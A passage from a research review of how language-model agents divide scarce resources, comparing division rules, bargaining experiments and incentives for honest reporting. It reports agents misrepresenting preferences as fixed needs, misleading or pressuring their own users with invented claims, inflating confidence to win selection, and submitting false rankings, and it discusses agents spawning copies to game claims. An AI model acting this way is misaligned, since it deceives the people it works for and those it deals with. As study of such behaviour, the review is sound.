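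How the problems expressed value also affected the divisions. In the random problems, one person's valuations of the 15 goods might add up to 450 and another's to 1,050, so maximising the total gives most of the goods to whoever has the higher numbers. On Spliddit, everyone's valuations add up to 1,000, and the models' divisions were considerably fairer. Equal totals don't fully explain the difference, because the Spliddit divisions were also fairer than those in random problems with equal totals. If each team using the cluster rates the importance of its own work, a model that maximises the total rating will favour the team that gives itself higher ratings.

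### Judging one's own share

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between models and people, with the model answering as a recipient. It gave every model the same 1,500 questions that 150 people had answered, each person judging ten divisions. In the questions, four pirates divide ten items. In one example, the pirate who answers values all the items at 236 and gets a trophy and a jacket worth 73, which is more than a fair share of one quarter (1/n), or 59. Some questions asked whether the share was acceptable, and others asked whether the pirate would keep it or swap with someone else.

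The seven main models gave the same answer as the matched person 55% to 67% of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent of them, agreed 61% of the time, less often than the small model Phi-4. Agreement was highest for very small and very large shares, on which people also agree with one another.

Most of the models were harder to satisfy than people. Han and colleagues compared how often people and models accepted shares that were close to a fair share or above it. When the questions showed only the respondent's own items, people accepted 80% of these shares and GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 33%. When the questions showed everyone's items, people accepted 86% and GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 19%. However, most models accepted envy-free divisions more often than people did.

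The question also changed the standard that models applied. Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models. When these models saw only their own items and were asked whether their share was acceptable, they mainly checked whether it was worth at least a quarter of the total value. When they were asked whether to swap, they mostly considered what they would gain, unless the division was already free of envy. All the models took most of the swaps that helped both sides, while people took such swaps less than half the time. Some people accepted swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most models never did.

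An agent with such strict standards could reject a split that its principal would gladly accept. But Han and colleagues left need and merit out of the scenarios, so a pirate had no reason to accept less because another needed more. The answers are therefore a poor guide to whether team 2's agent would give up hours to help team 1 meet its deadline.

### Why some studies find equality and others total value

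Models have also produced very unequal divisions when the prompt drew attention to productivity. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 models assign tasks to 12 smaller language models of unequal ability. Each task counted as a benefit to its recipient, like paid work. The study included 63 simulations of 50 tasks each. After every round, the allocating model received information on how much the group had achieved relative to its costs and how unequal the distribution was.

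The models scored between 0.42 and 0.64 on equality, where 1 means that everyone gets the same number of tasks. Random assignment scored 0.82. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models put productivity ahead of equality, but the models did not gain much productivity by doing so. GPT-5 scored 0.42 on equality and 44 on productivity. Always giving the next task to whoever had received the fewest scored 0.96 on equality and 39 on productivity, while a simple rule that favoured the most productive recipients reached 122 on productivity. GPT-5's unequal distribution may therefore owe as much to poor judgement about who could do the work as to any principle. The models could see only the three most recent turns, which would have made this harder to judge.

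| Study | What the model divided | What it knew about the parties | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and colleagues | One kidney | Equal need, different past behaviour | Equal chances |
| Lukk | $10,000 | Same hardship, different names | Equal amounts |
| Cookson and colleagues | Indivisible goods | How much each person values each good | High total value |
| Shi and colleagues | Tasks | Ability and past performance | More tasks for some recipients |

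Differences in the prompts may explain part of the apparent conflict between these results. Models divide equally when the prompt gives no difference between the parties that they accept as relevant, and unequally when it gives figures for value or productivity, which they use to set the shares. The rare-disease cases also fit this pattern to some extent, despite the label "equality", because refusing a very expensive therapy leaves more money for everyone else. This explanation is tentative because the studies also differ in their models, instructions and answer formats.

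An early result on ChatGPT suggests that a model may use claims in the same way. *ChatGPT as a Negotiator* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in dialogues about funding for a work-study programme, the proceeds from selling a company, and employee bonuses. Both models tended to divide proportionally by default, and both followed an instruction to put equality first. Sale proceeds and bonuses usually depend on what each person owns or has contributed, so proportional division is natural there. Both models are very old, and they may divide differently as arbiters than as negotiators.

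If the pattern holds, a model that knows only the teams' claims of 60 and 180 hours would probably divide the cluster in proportion to them. One that also knows how valuable each team's work is might give most of the hours to the more valuable project. It is harder to predict how a model would take the teams' needs into account. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) reproduces one model's answer about funding for library branches. The answer recommends a basic level of service for every branch, then extra money for busy branches and underserved neighbourhoods. This resembles a need floor, but it is a single answer, and none of the branches had a prior claim to a larger share.

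## How language model agents split resources when they negotiate

An agent that negotiates for a principal has a stake in the result, so it may ask for more than it would award that principal if it were a neutral arbiter.

No published experiment seems to have given language model agents a claims problem, in which recognised claims add up to more than the estate, and compared their agreements with the standard division rules. The closest experiment compares agreements only with proportional shares, and its parties have no claims in the strict sense. Other studies use agents with private projects, valuations or deadlines. We can't infer from these studies which rule the two teams' agents would follow, but they do show how often agents split things equally and what makes them stop doing so.

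### Sharing a road

In *Sharing the Road*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) simulated two agents negotiating over road space, one for all the autonomous vehicles on a road and the other for all the human-driven ones. Both agents knew the density of each kind of traffic. In each of up to five rounds, they publicly stated the share of the road they wanted, and they reached a deal if the shares totaled no more than the whole road. Each round of delay reduced the value of the outcome by a tenth. If they had no deal after five rounds, each side received a share in proportion to its density. Both agents ran on Gemma 3 12B, a small model.

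When both agents were told to get as much road as possible and given some background facts about traffic, they agreed in only 43 of 135 trials. In these agreements, the autonomous vehicles tended to get more than their proportional share when they were the smaller group and less when they were the larger one. The students who bargained in Vienna also settled, on average, between the proportional and the equal split.

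Purely selfish bargaining could produce the same pattern, though. After four rounds of delay, a share is worth 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of its original value. Suppose autonomous vehicles make up a quarter of the traffic. If the talks fail, they get a quarter of the road, worth 0.164 after the delay, and the human-driven vehicles get the rest, worth 0.492. An immediate deal saves the remaining 0.344. If the agents split this saving equally, the autonomous vehicles get 0.336 of the road, well above a quarter.

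The densities also differ from claims. They never added up to more than 1, the amount of road to share, so there would be no shortage even if we treated them as claims. The experiment therefore can't show whether the agreements come closest to CEA, CEL or the Talmud rule.

Instructions to be fair made agreement much easier. When both agents were told to seek a division that was fair to both groups, they agreed in 99% of trials. But in about a quarter of the trials, they asked for so little that more of the road went unused than the study's standard of efficiency allowed.

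Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, used a bargaining game that looks more like a claims problem. Two agents talk, each states how much it values a stock of 100 tokens, and the game divides the tokens in proportion to the stated values. The true values are private preferences. The agents choose only how much to ask for, because the game imposes the proportional rule, so we can't tell from their choices which rule they would have agreed on.

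### Equal splits as a shortcut

The best evidence on equal splitting comes from Yao and colleagues' game of wood, stone and private projects. The agents have no claims to the shared resources, but their projects determine what they require, and these requirements are something like needs. Each agent starts with information about only its own requirements. The two can describe their projects to each other before they buy, and they did so in more than half of the rounds.

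Yao and colleagues ran 720 four-round games with every pairing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. They used only scenarios that each model could solve alone when shown both sets of projects, so a poor result points to a problem in the negotiation rather than the arithmetic. The scenarios differed in how strongly the agents' goals conflicted. In the hardest ones, the two agents together could earn at most about what either could have earned with the whole pool.

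A round counted as an equal split if both agents requested the same quantity of a shared resource. Equal splits made up 12.5% of rounds. Of these, 48.8% fell short of the best possible total, and the rest reached it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 split equally most often (15.9%) and GPT-5 mini least often (10.7%).

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a test in which two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B, and predicts that they will tend to halve both goods. The paper doesn't report any runs of the test. Agent 1 values A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and agent 2 values them the other way round. If they halve both goods, each gets a value of 150. If each takes all of its preferred good, each gets 200. Both divisions give the agents equal value, but the second gives each of them more, so an agent aiming for equality would have no reason to prefer the first.

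To see whether equal splits came from a lack of information, Yao and colleagues ran 120 more games, all between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, in which the instructions showed each agent the other's projects. Equal splits that fell short of the best total dropped from 5.0% of rounds to 1.7%. The resources and rewards had not changed, so agents committed to equal quantities could have kept splitting equally. The drop suggests that they had been using the equal split as a shortcut, a safe and acceptable division that let them avoid finding out what the other side needed.

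The agents' behavior over several rounds also suggests a shortcut. When the best joint plan gives one agent more than the other, two agents that want equality can take turns getting the larger reward. But the larger reward switched agents in only 16.3% of consecutive rounds, and it alternated through all four rounds in only 2.2% of games.

The test is evidence against a commitment to equal amounts in one pair of models, but it doesn't rule out a concern for equal benefits. An agent that wanted both sides to earn the same would also stop splitting the resources equally once it saw the projects, because equal quantities can produce very unequal rewards.

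Showing the projects also made the agents more likely to repeat a plan they could have improved. In rounds where they had stayed within the supply but could have done better, they repeated their previous purchases unchanged 23.1% of the time without the extra information and 46.7% with it. Their average joint reward still rose, from 79.6% to 85.3% of the maximum, but they found the best plan no more often. Agents with full information seem to have settled quickly on a decent plan and then stuck with it. If the two teams' agents did the same, they might keep last week's split after one team's needs had changed.

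Agents can also default to equal shares without exchanging messages. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), copies of Gemini Pro bid for shares of a network's capacity. Each agent pays its bid and receives a share equal to its bid divided by the total of all bids. Suppose two agents each value the whole capacity at 2. If each considers only its own immediate gain, both end up bidding 0.5. Each gets half the capacity, worth 1, and keeps 0.5 after paying. If both bid 0.1 instead, each still gets half but keeps 0.9. When told in their instructions that lower bids would benefit everyone, the agents reduced their bids together.

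The agents in this game had no claims or needs, only valuations, and each knew only its own. In their written reasoning, they assumed that the other agent's valuation was the same as theirs. Yao, Chen and Zhang then made the valuations of two agents differ. When the difference was small, the agents went on acting alike, even if one of them could have gained by acting differently. When it was large, they switched abruptly to whatever was best for themselves. Yao, Chen and Zhang do not say how large the difference had to be.

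Such a switch would have a large effect on who gets the capacity. A self-interested agent raises its bid until the last unit it bids brings in exactly as much as it costs. For two agents with valuations V₁ and V₂ and bids x₁ and x₂, that gives

V₁x₂ / (x₁ + x₂)² = 1 and V₂x₁ / (x₁ + x₂)² = 1,

so x₁/x₂ = V₁/V₂, and each agent's share is proportional to its valuation. With valuations of 2 and 1, the split would jump from half each to two thirds and one third. An experiment with two similar teams could therefore find equal division, and the same agents might still divide proportionally when one team values the cluster far more than the other.

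### Needs that both sides can see

In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), two agents negotiated for three rounds over how to divide a hospital's beds, ventilators, drugs, nursing hours and surgery slots among eight patients. In one case, five patients needed intensive care but there were only three beds. Both agents saw each patient's condition, needs, personal details and approximate chance of survival from the start. No patient had a prior claim to anything, and the agents had no share of their own, so they were in effect two arbiters trying to persuade each other.

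Chaki and colleagues gave one agent texts on an ethical theory. Its opponent received either no such guidance or instructions to favour certain demographic groups over medical need. They ran 600 debates, one for each combination of 50 patient groups, six theories and two kinds of opponent. Each patient's score was the fraction of their resource needs that the allocation met. The table shows the average score of the worst-off patient in each agent's final allocation.

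| Theory given to the guided agent | Guided agent | Unguided opponent | Guided agent | Biased opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: greatest total benefit | 0.504 | 0.418 | 0.462 | 0.233 |
| Egalitarian: least inequality | 0.673 | 0.573 | 0.615 | 0.283 |
| Rawlsian: most for the worst-off | 0.668 | 0.371 | 0.593 | 0.061 |
| Prioritarian: extra weight for the disadvantaged | 0.743 | 0.658 | 0.711 | 0.503 |
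| Care ethics: extra weight for the vulnerable | 0.703 | 0.525 | 0.615 | 0.185 |

In every pairing, the guided agent treated the worst-off patient better than its opponent did. But the agent that followed Rawls's theory, which judges an allocation by how the worst-off person fares, did worse on this measure than three of the others. A principal who tells an agent to follow an ethical theory therefore can't rely on getting the division the theory prescribes.

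Chaki and colleagues conclude that debate can lead to fairer allocations than either agent would reach alone, but the averages only weakly support this. The two agents often still proposed different allocations at the end of the debate, and the guided agent did worse against a biased opponent than against an unguided one. The scoring is also lenient, because it counts a patient's need for nursing as met after a single hour, which makes spreading resources thinly look better than it is. By this measure, giving team 1 five hours of cluster time would count as meeting its need, although its job takes 50.

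Agents may also ignore a visible need when meeting it would use up their own resources. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), five agents running on small models earn energy by answering exam questions and spend it on all the text they generate. An agent that runs out of energy shuts down, and only a donation can revive it. All agents can see each other's energy levels. They donated to revive others to any notable extent only when instructed to maximise the group's total energy rather than their own, and sometimes shut down themselves as a result.

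These agents gave away energy they already held rather than negotiating over a common stock. Reviving another agent can also increase the group's total, so the donations may not reflect concern for need itself. Still, the result suggests that how team 2's agent responds to team 1's deadline will depend heavily on whether its principal has asked it to look after one team or both.

### Needs as arguments

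When needs are private, negotiators present them as arguments. In the campsite task, for example, two campers divide a fixed stock of food, water and firewood. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used it as one of seven negotiation games in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*. Each camper has a private value for a unit of each item. The campers have no recognised claims, and formally they have preferences rather than needs.

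When agents negotiate over food and water, they can argue from need. An agent whose camper values water most might say that the camper has a long hike ahead and can't manage without two extra packages. The other agent can't tell whether this is a real need, a strong preference or an invention. The argument is worth trying because people compensate for needs much more readily than for tastes, as Yaari and Bar-Hillel's survey about grapefruit and avocados showed.

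Pan and colleagues also measured how often agents in all seven games used a related tactic, presenting a flexible preference as a fixed requirement. In one run, a user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". Agents did this in 2.9% of runs when they worked from written instructions alone and in 17.4% when they could consult a user. Use of the tactic was almost unrelated to how much agents earned.

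Need-based arguments can make agreement harder even when they rest on true facts that both sides have been given. In some of the road negotiations that Zhou and colleagues ran, only the agent for human-driven vehicles had instructions to be fair. The agents agreed in 70% of these trials without background facts about traffic, but in only 55% with them. Given the facts, the agent for human-driven vehicles justified a bigger share by citing slow human reactions and the need for larger safety gaps. This could count as fair by its instructions, because its group did need more space per vehicle.

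The case most like that of the two teams is an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which five coding agents share a machine. The agents have real needs for machine time but no claims to it, only equal budgets of credits. Their requested times and bids are public, while their deadlines and remaining credits are private. The agents are told to settle the order mainly by bids.

They appealed to other principles anyway. Depending on the model, agents argued that the shortest job should go first in 14% to 50% of rounds, and that the earliest deadline should in 2% to 32%. Claude Opus 5 argued for the shortest job in 44% of rounds and for the earliest deadline in only 3%. Agents made concessions for the general good, such as giving way to an agent that was running out of time, in at most 7% of rounds. These figures are approximate because other language models did the classifying.

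Shortest job first is practical because it relies on the requested length, which is public, and doesn't require knowing private deadlines. But it favours small requests whether or not they are urgent. In the cluster example, it would put team 1's request for 60 hours ahead of team 2's request for 180, which happens to help the team with the greater need. If team 2 had the Friday deadline, the rule would hurt it.

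Urgency also affected how much the agents bid. In the first of four successive tasks, agents running on GLM-5.3 bid an average of 101 credits when they were short of time and 46 when they weren't. By the third task the pattern had reversed, and they bid 70 when short of time and 225 when not. Kumar and colleagues suggest that agents had become better at judging when they could no longer finish, and stepped aside. That resembles triage, except that the agent gives up its own principal's place, when the principal might have preferred it to keep trying.

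### Patience

Parties that can afford to wait usually get better terms, and this can produce splits that look like the work of a fairness rule. In the standard model of bargaining, two parties take turns making offers over a fixed amount. A settlement one round later is worth only a fraction δ of what it is worth now, and a higher δ means more patience. Let x be the share party 1 keeps when it makes the offer, and y the share party 2 keeps when it does. Each offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless, so 1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x. Solving these equations gives

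x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

Suppose the two teams have agreed that team 2 gets the 90 hours team 1 doesn't claim. They bargain over the other 60, and team 2 makes the first offer.

| Team 1's δ | Team 2's δ | Hours for team 1 / team 2 | Rule with the closest split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 28.4 / 121.6 | Contested garment (30 / 120) |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 17.1 / 132.9 | CEL (15 / 135) |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 38.6 / 111.4 | Proportional (37.5 / 112.5) |

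Small changes in patience are enough to imitate three different rules, although neither agent is following any of them.

Language model agents respond strongly to patience. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models, in which a buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The agents bargained for profit and had no claims or needs. Only the buyer knew how high demand would be, but both agents knew how patient each side was supposed to be. These patience settings accounted for 90% of the variation that the experimental conditions produced in the split. The models' capability, the level of demand and who made the first offer accounted for the rest.

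Liang and Xu point out that the patience in an agent's instructions need not match how much delay actually hurts its principal. Team 1 could tell its agent to negotiate as if it had all month. This might win more hours, but if the other agent held out too, the talks could run past Friday and leave team 1 with nothing. The best patience setting in the experiment also depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling.

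### Models, opening offers and users

The choice of model also affects the split. When both agents used models from the same provider, the buyer's average share of the joint profit was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. In negotiations between different providers' leading models, swapping the buyer's and seller's models changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. More capable models did not always do better, as the leading Qwen model was the weakest seller against other providers' models. These differences make it risky to infer a norm from negotiations between copies of one model.

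Agents can agree to a split by mistake. In 19.2% of negotiations, the least capable models in Liang and Xu's experiment agreed to contracts that lost money for one side, while the leading models never did.

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Rationality* that opening offers strongly predict the final agreement, and that some models systematically earn more than others. In the resource game with private projects, agents sometimes told the other side exactly how much of a resource to take, typically in the first message, before they had learned anything about its projects. In opening rounds, the other agent followed 20.4% of these proposals exactly. If team 2's agent opened by proposing 112 hours for itself, an agreement close to that figure might reflect the order of the messages more than support for the proportional rule.

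An agent may also bargain differently when its principal takes part. Pan and colleagues ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models and compared agents given only written instructions with agents that could consult a user, played by another language model. The other side's agent always worked alone. On average, having a user raised a party's payout by 13.7%. The gain was 25.9% in a game about splitting $100, but there was no significant change in the campsite game.

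This difference probably comes from the games themselves. In the $100 game, a firmer stance helps because every dollar for one side is a dollar less for the other. In the campsite game, it also matters whether the agents discover that one camper cares more about water and the other about firewood. The two teams are dividing a single resource, so the $100 game is the better guide, and a team that stays involved might get more hours than one that leaves everything to its agent.

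The gain in payouts came from what the user contributed. It vanished when the user answered every question with a phrase like "I'll leave it to you". About half of it remained when the user had a proper conversation with the agent at the start and gave such replies afterward. But in 14.3% of the runs with an active user, the agent misled or unduly pressured the user at least once. One agent pushed its user to accept a price by claiming that the seller refused to go lower, which the seller had never said.

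Finally, agents that meet repeatedly can trade favours. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, agents running on GLM-5.3 formed lasting alliances in 27% of rounds and traded favours in 18%, but did neither when they could not remember earlier rounds. The teams share their cluster every week. If their agents remember past negotiations, team 2 may accept only 90 hours this week because it received extra time last week or expects extra time next week.

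## Overstated claims: theory and experiments on honest reporting

The division rules take each party's claim as given. If the organisation has a record of who paid for the cluster, no agent can raise its team's claim by asserting a larger one. Often, though, the only number available is the agent's own report. Under the standard rules, a larger report never reduces a party's award and usually increases it.

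### What an inflated claim gains

Suppose team 1's agent reports a claim of 120 hours instead of 60. The table shows team 1's award in hours:

| Rule | Team 1 reports 60, team 2 reports 180 | Team 1 reports 120, team 2 reports 180 | Both report 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 37.5 | 60 | 75 |
| CEA | 60 | 75 | 75 |
| Contested garment | 30 | 60 | 75 |
| CEL | 15 | 45 | 75 |

Team 1 needs only 50 hours to finish its job, so a smaller lie may be enough. A report of 90 is sufficient under the proportional rule, 100 under the contested garment rule and 130 under CEL. CEA gives the team enough even if its agent is honest, but under the other three rules the team with the urgent job has a strong reason to lie.

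If both teams report the whole estate, all four rules give them 75 hours each. Ashlagi, Karagözoğlu and Klaus proved a general version of this result in 2012, which Zumer and colleagues summarise. It applies when parties may claim any amount up to a common limit and the rule hands out the whole estate, treats equal claims equally and never gives a smaller claim a larger award. In equilibrium, meaning that no party can gain by changing only its own report, each party gets an equal share of the estate, or the limit if that is smaller.

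A party with less than an equal share can raise its report to the limit. No other party then has a larger claim, so none gets a larger award, and the party that raised its report gets at least an equal share. In equilibrium, therefore, every party gets at least an equal share, and since the awards cannot exceed the estate, each gets exactly an equal share.

When teams can claim freely, the rules all give the same division, which ignores the differences between the teams' entitlements. Team 2 paid for three quarters of the cluster but gets half of the hours. The choice of rule therefore matters only if something keeps the reports close to the truth.

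### Splitting and merging claims

An agent can also change the number of claims. This is easier for software than for people, because an agent may be able to start copies of itself, and an arbiter that sees only messages may not know that several agents have the same principal. Suppose team 2 divides its claim of 180 hours among copies. The table shows the total that team 2 gets:

| Rule | One claim of 180 | Two claims of 90 | Nine claims of 20 |
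|---|---|---|---|
| CEA | 90 | 100 | 135 |
| Proportional | 112.5 | 112.5 | 112.5 |
| Talmud | 120 | 120 | 99 |
| CEL | 135 | 120 | 99 |

Under CEA, each extra claimant collects another equal award. With nine copies of team 2, team 1 is one of ten parties and gets 15 hours, the same as under CEL against a single team 2. A guaranteed minimum for each party has the same weakness, since every copy would collect its own minimum.

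CEL has the opposite weakness, in that separate claimants gain by merging. It takes the same number of hours from each claimant, so a team with two claims loses that number twice. Zumer and colleagues cite a 2007 result by Moreno-Ternero that covers the whole TAL family between CEL and CEA. Under a rule in this family, claimants cannot gain by splitting when the estate is more than θ times the total claims, and cannot gain by merging when it is less.

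The Talmud rule, with θ = 1/2, is therefore safe against splitting as long as the cluster has more than 120 hours. If an outage cut the supply to 100 hours, team 2 could raise its award from 70 to 80 hours by splitting its claim into four claims of 45.

Only the proportional rule is always safe against both. Besides that safety, O'Neill's result needs four mild conditions:

- the rule ignores the parties' names;
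- it hands out the whole estate;
- a claimant who is owed nothing doesn't affect the others;
- small changes in the claims produce only small changes in the awards.

These conditions lead to the proportional rule because the teams' claims can be split into 240 claims of one hour each. The 240 claims are identical, so each gets 150/240 of an hour, or 0.625. Merging them back doesn't change a team's total, so team 1 must get 60 × 0.625 = 37.5 hours and team 2 the other 112.5. The same method works for fractions of an hour, and the last condition extends it to all other claims.

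An organisation could avoid the problem under any rule by allowing each principal one claim, however many agents the principal runs, but it would then have to know whom each agent works for. If it cannot find out, the proportional rule has an advantage over CEA, even for someone who considers CEA fairer.

### When claims cost something to support

The proportional rule still rewards a party that exaggerates its claim. Courts discourage exaggeration by demanding evidence and fining people who lie, but this makes honest creditors pay for lawyers and documents too. Zumer and colleagues ask which rules and costs would lead every party to report exactly what it is owed.

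In their model, a report has a true part, up to what the party is owed, and a false part beyond that. Each true hour costs pᵀ to support, and each false hour costs pᶠ, which is at least as much. Both costs are in the same units as the awards:

net gain = award − pᵀ × true part − pᶠ × false part.

Whether honesty pays depends on the marginal gain, the increase in a party's award for each further hour it claims. If proving an owed hour costs more than the marginal gain, the party does better to leave that hour out. If a false hour costs less than the marginal gain, the party does better to add it. Since the costs have to work for every possible estate and set of claims, a rule is truthful exactly when

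- pᵀ is no greater than the rule's smallest marginal gain in any case, and
- pᶠ is no less than its largest.

The model does not allow anyone to claim more than the estate, so team 2's claim is 150 hours in what follows.

Under the proportional rule, party i's marginal gain from claiming more is E × (the others' claims) / C². If team 1 claims 150 hours and team 2 claims 1, claiming another hour brings team 1 only 0.007 of an hour. If team 1 claims 2 and team 2 claims 149, it brings 0.98. More extreme claims bring the gain arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. Honest proof must therefore take no hours from a team, and each false hour claimed must take away at least one.

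Under CEA, a party gains a full hour for each hour it claims up to the common award, and nothing beyond that. Honest reporting therefore also requires free proof and a cost of at least 1 per false hour. With claims of 60 and 150, team 2 gets 90 hours whether it claims 90 or 150, so it has no reason to pay for proof of the last 60.

Under the contested garment rule, each further hour claimed brings exactly half an hour, as long as neither claim exceeds the estate. The rule is truthful whenever pᵀ is at most 1/2 and pᶠ is at least 1/2. Suppose supporting a claim subtracts 0.1 from a team's payoff for each true hour and 0.6 for each false hour. An honest team 1 gets 30 hours and loses 6, which leaves 24. If it reports 120, it gets 60 hours but loses 6 + 36, which leaves 18. If each false hour subtracted only 0.4, the same lie would leave 30, so team 1 would lie.

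CEL gives two parties the same shares as the contested garment rule under the model's limit on claims. With three or more parties, CEL can give a small claimant nothing, and a party that expects nothing will not pay to prove its claim.

No rule for two parties has a wider truthful range than the contested garment rule, and Zumer and colleagues also prove a limit for larger groups. With three parties and an estate of 150 hours, if each party claims 150, the average award is 50, or a third of an hour per hour claimed, so the smallest marginal gain cannot exceed 1/3. If each claims 75, the average award is still 50, or two thirds of an hour per hour claimed, so the largest marginal gain cannot be below 2/3. For N parties, the smallest marginal gain is at most 1/N and the largest is at least 1 − 1/N.

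TAL-1/N, the member of the TAL family with θ = 1/N, reaches both limits. Since no claim exceeds the estate, the estate is always large enough to give everyone 1/N of their claim. The rule therefore never enters the phase where claiming more can gain a party nothing. A party that receives just 1/N of its claim gains 1/N of an hour for each hour it adds, and the others gain between 1/2 and 1 − 1/N. TAL-1/N therefore has the widest truthful range of any rule whose awards change smoothly except at a finite number of kinks. For two parties, it is the contested garment rule.

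Even if nobody lies, proving claims uses up part of what is being divided. If proving each true hour takes the equivalent of 0.1 hours, claims of 60 and 150 hours use up the equivalent of 21 of the 150 hours. An organisation that makes lying harder may also make honest claims harder to prove, for example by demanding more documents. TAL-1/N keeps this loss as low as truthful reporting allows, because it needs the smallest penalty on false claims.

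The result is less damaging to the proportional rule than it appears, because it requires the same two costs to work in every possible case, even when one party claims everything and the other almost nothing. With claims of 60 and 150, the proportional rule keeps both teams honest if true hours cost at most 0.2 and false hours at least 0.51. An organisation that knows roughly what claims to expect could probably use the rule with small costs of proof. CEA's failure is also partly harmless, since the awards stay the same if team 2 claims only the 90 hours it will receive.

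TAL-1/N best encourages honesty in a large group, but it is a poor choice for protecting parties with small claims. As the number of parties grows, 1/N shrinks and the rule approaches CEL, which favours large claims. If the three wives shared an estate of 300, for example, TAL-1/N would give them 33.3, 83.3 and 183.3, compared with 50, 100 and 150 under the Talmud rule.

The model also assumes a real shortage. If the teams were owed 60 and 80 hours, 10 of the 150 would be left over, and either team could collect all 10 under every rule by adding them to its claim.

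### What a cost could be for software agents

The organisation could require each agent to run a short test that shows how long its job takes, but the test would use machine time even when the agent is honest. The organisation could instead charge a fixed price for every hour claimed, much as Yao and colleagues made agents pay for their bids for network capacity.

A fixed price is a poor way to encourage honesty because it treats true and false hours alike. With three or more parties, no single price works under any rule, since pᵀ would have to be at most 1/N and pᶠ at least 1 − 1/N. With two parties, only a price of half an hour per hour claimed works. Under the contested garment rule, an agent would then gain exactly what it is charged for each extra hour, so it would have no reason to prefer the truth to any other report. Honest claims of 60 and 150 hours would also be charged the equivalent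 of 105 hours in total.

A penalty after the fact looks more promising. The scheduler already records how many hours each job uses, so the organisation could penalise a team for hours it claimed but left idle. This would deter false claims and add little burden to true ones. It works for claims based on need, but claims based on payment would have to be checked against the accounts. An agent could also avoid the penalty by running pointless work in its spare hours.

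Penalties of this kind would also fall on agents that make honest mistakes. Team 1's agent, for example, might ask for 70 hours because it misjudged the job. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether five leading agents could predict how much of a budget they still needed. At each step of a task, the agent had to give a lower and an upper bound and warn if it was unlikely to finish. Stronger agents were only somewhat better at this, with a correlation of about 0.35 between general ability and awareness of the budget. Lin and colleagues report that agents can improve at these estimates with training.

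### Do agents lie when it pays?

Nobody seems to have tested whether agents overstate their claims under the standard division rules, but two experiments from 2026 show how agents report in other settings where their reports decide who gets what.

The first experiment, from *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), concerns confidence. Six agents each found material to answer a query, and a platform selected the two that reported the most confidence in their contributions. The agents ran on two small Qwen models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each agent stated its confidence before it learned what was at stake, then reported it again under different payoffs, across 200 queries.

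When selection was all that mattered, agents reported confidence that was on average 0.218 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than when they were simply asked again. Of the agents whose first statement would have excluded them, 95.8% now reported high enough confidence to pass the original cutoff. A penalty for inaccurate confidence reduced the average increase to 0.070, but 51.6% still passed the cutoff.

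The penalty failed because it grew with the square of the exaggeration, while selection was all or nothing. Exaggerating by 0.1 adds a penalty of only 0.01 but may be enough to win the whole benefit of selection. Team 1's job is also all or nothing, but in the model of costly claims every hour has the same value, so a penalty that should deter an ordinary claimant might not deter team 1.

In another test, the agents could use a tool that calculated the expected payoff of every possible report. With the accuracy penalty alone, 75.3% passed the cutoff, so the tool seems to have made agents more willing to exaggerate. When Zhou and colleagues also deducted from each agent's payoff whatever it gained from being selected, only 2.1% passed the cutoff. A version that also penalized agents for displacing others reduced this to 0.8%.

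This remedy is hard to transfer to the cluster. The benefit of winning is the machine time itself, and a team that had to give up everything it gained would have no use for the award. The deduction would have to be in something else of value, such as credits for future weeks, and be accurate. When the platform misjudged the benefit of selection by 5%, the better of the two versions selected the same agents in the same order as under honest reporting in only 46.5% of cases.

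Agents are much more honest when honesty benefits them. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had agents running on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rank five possible partners, such as employers or schools. A mechanism then used the rankings to match agents with partners. Each agent knew everyone's preferences and could submit a false ranking.

Under deferred acceptance, every acceptance stays provisional until the end, so an applicant loses nothing by ranking a popular school first. Agents reported their true ranking 95% of the time, compared with about 55% for people in a similar experiment. Under the Boston mechanism, each acceptance is immediately final, so an applicant rejected by a popular school may find the next choice already full. Agents often submitted false rankings under this mechanism, and those that did tended to get better partners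 than if everyone had been honest.

The agents also made mistakes. Under a variant of deferred acceptance in which lying occasionally helps, they told the truth 87% of the time (people did so about 70% of the time), and lying often left them worse off. Under a different mechanism, where honesty is always best, agents running on Gemini were truthful in only about 70% to 90% of cases. Describing the task as a job market rather than a school or nursery allocation lowered honesty by about four percentage points.

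Some agents mentioned the names of the mechanisms or the theory behind them, although the instructions did not. They may therefore have relied partly on what they had read about these well-known mechanisms, and might be less skilled at exploiting an unfamiliar division rule. Still, both experiments suggest that agents adjust their reports to get better outcomes. When overstating a claim carries no penalty, every standard rule rewards exaggeration by someone who always wants more, so these agents would probably exaggerate.

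### Exaggerated needs

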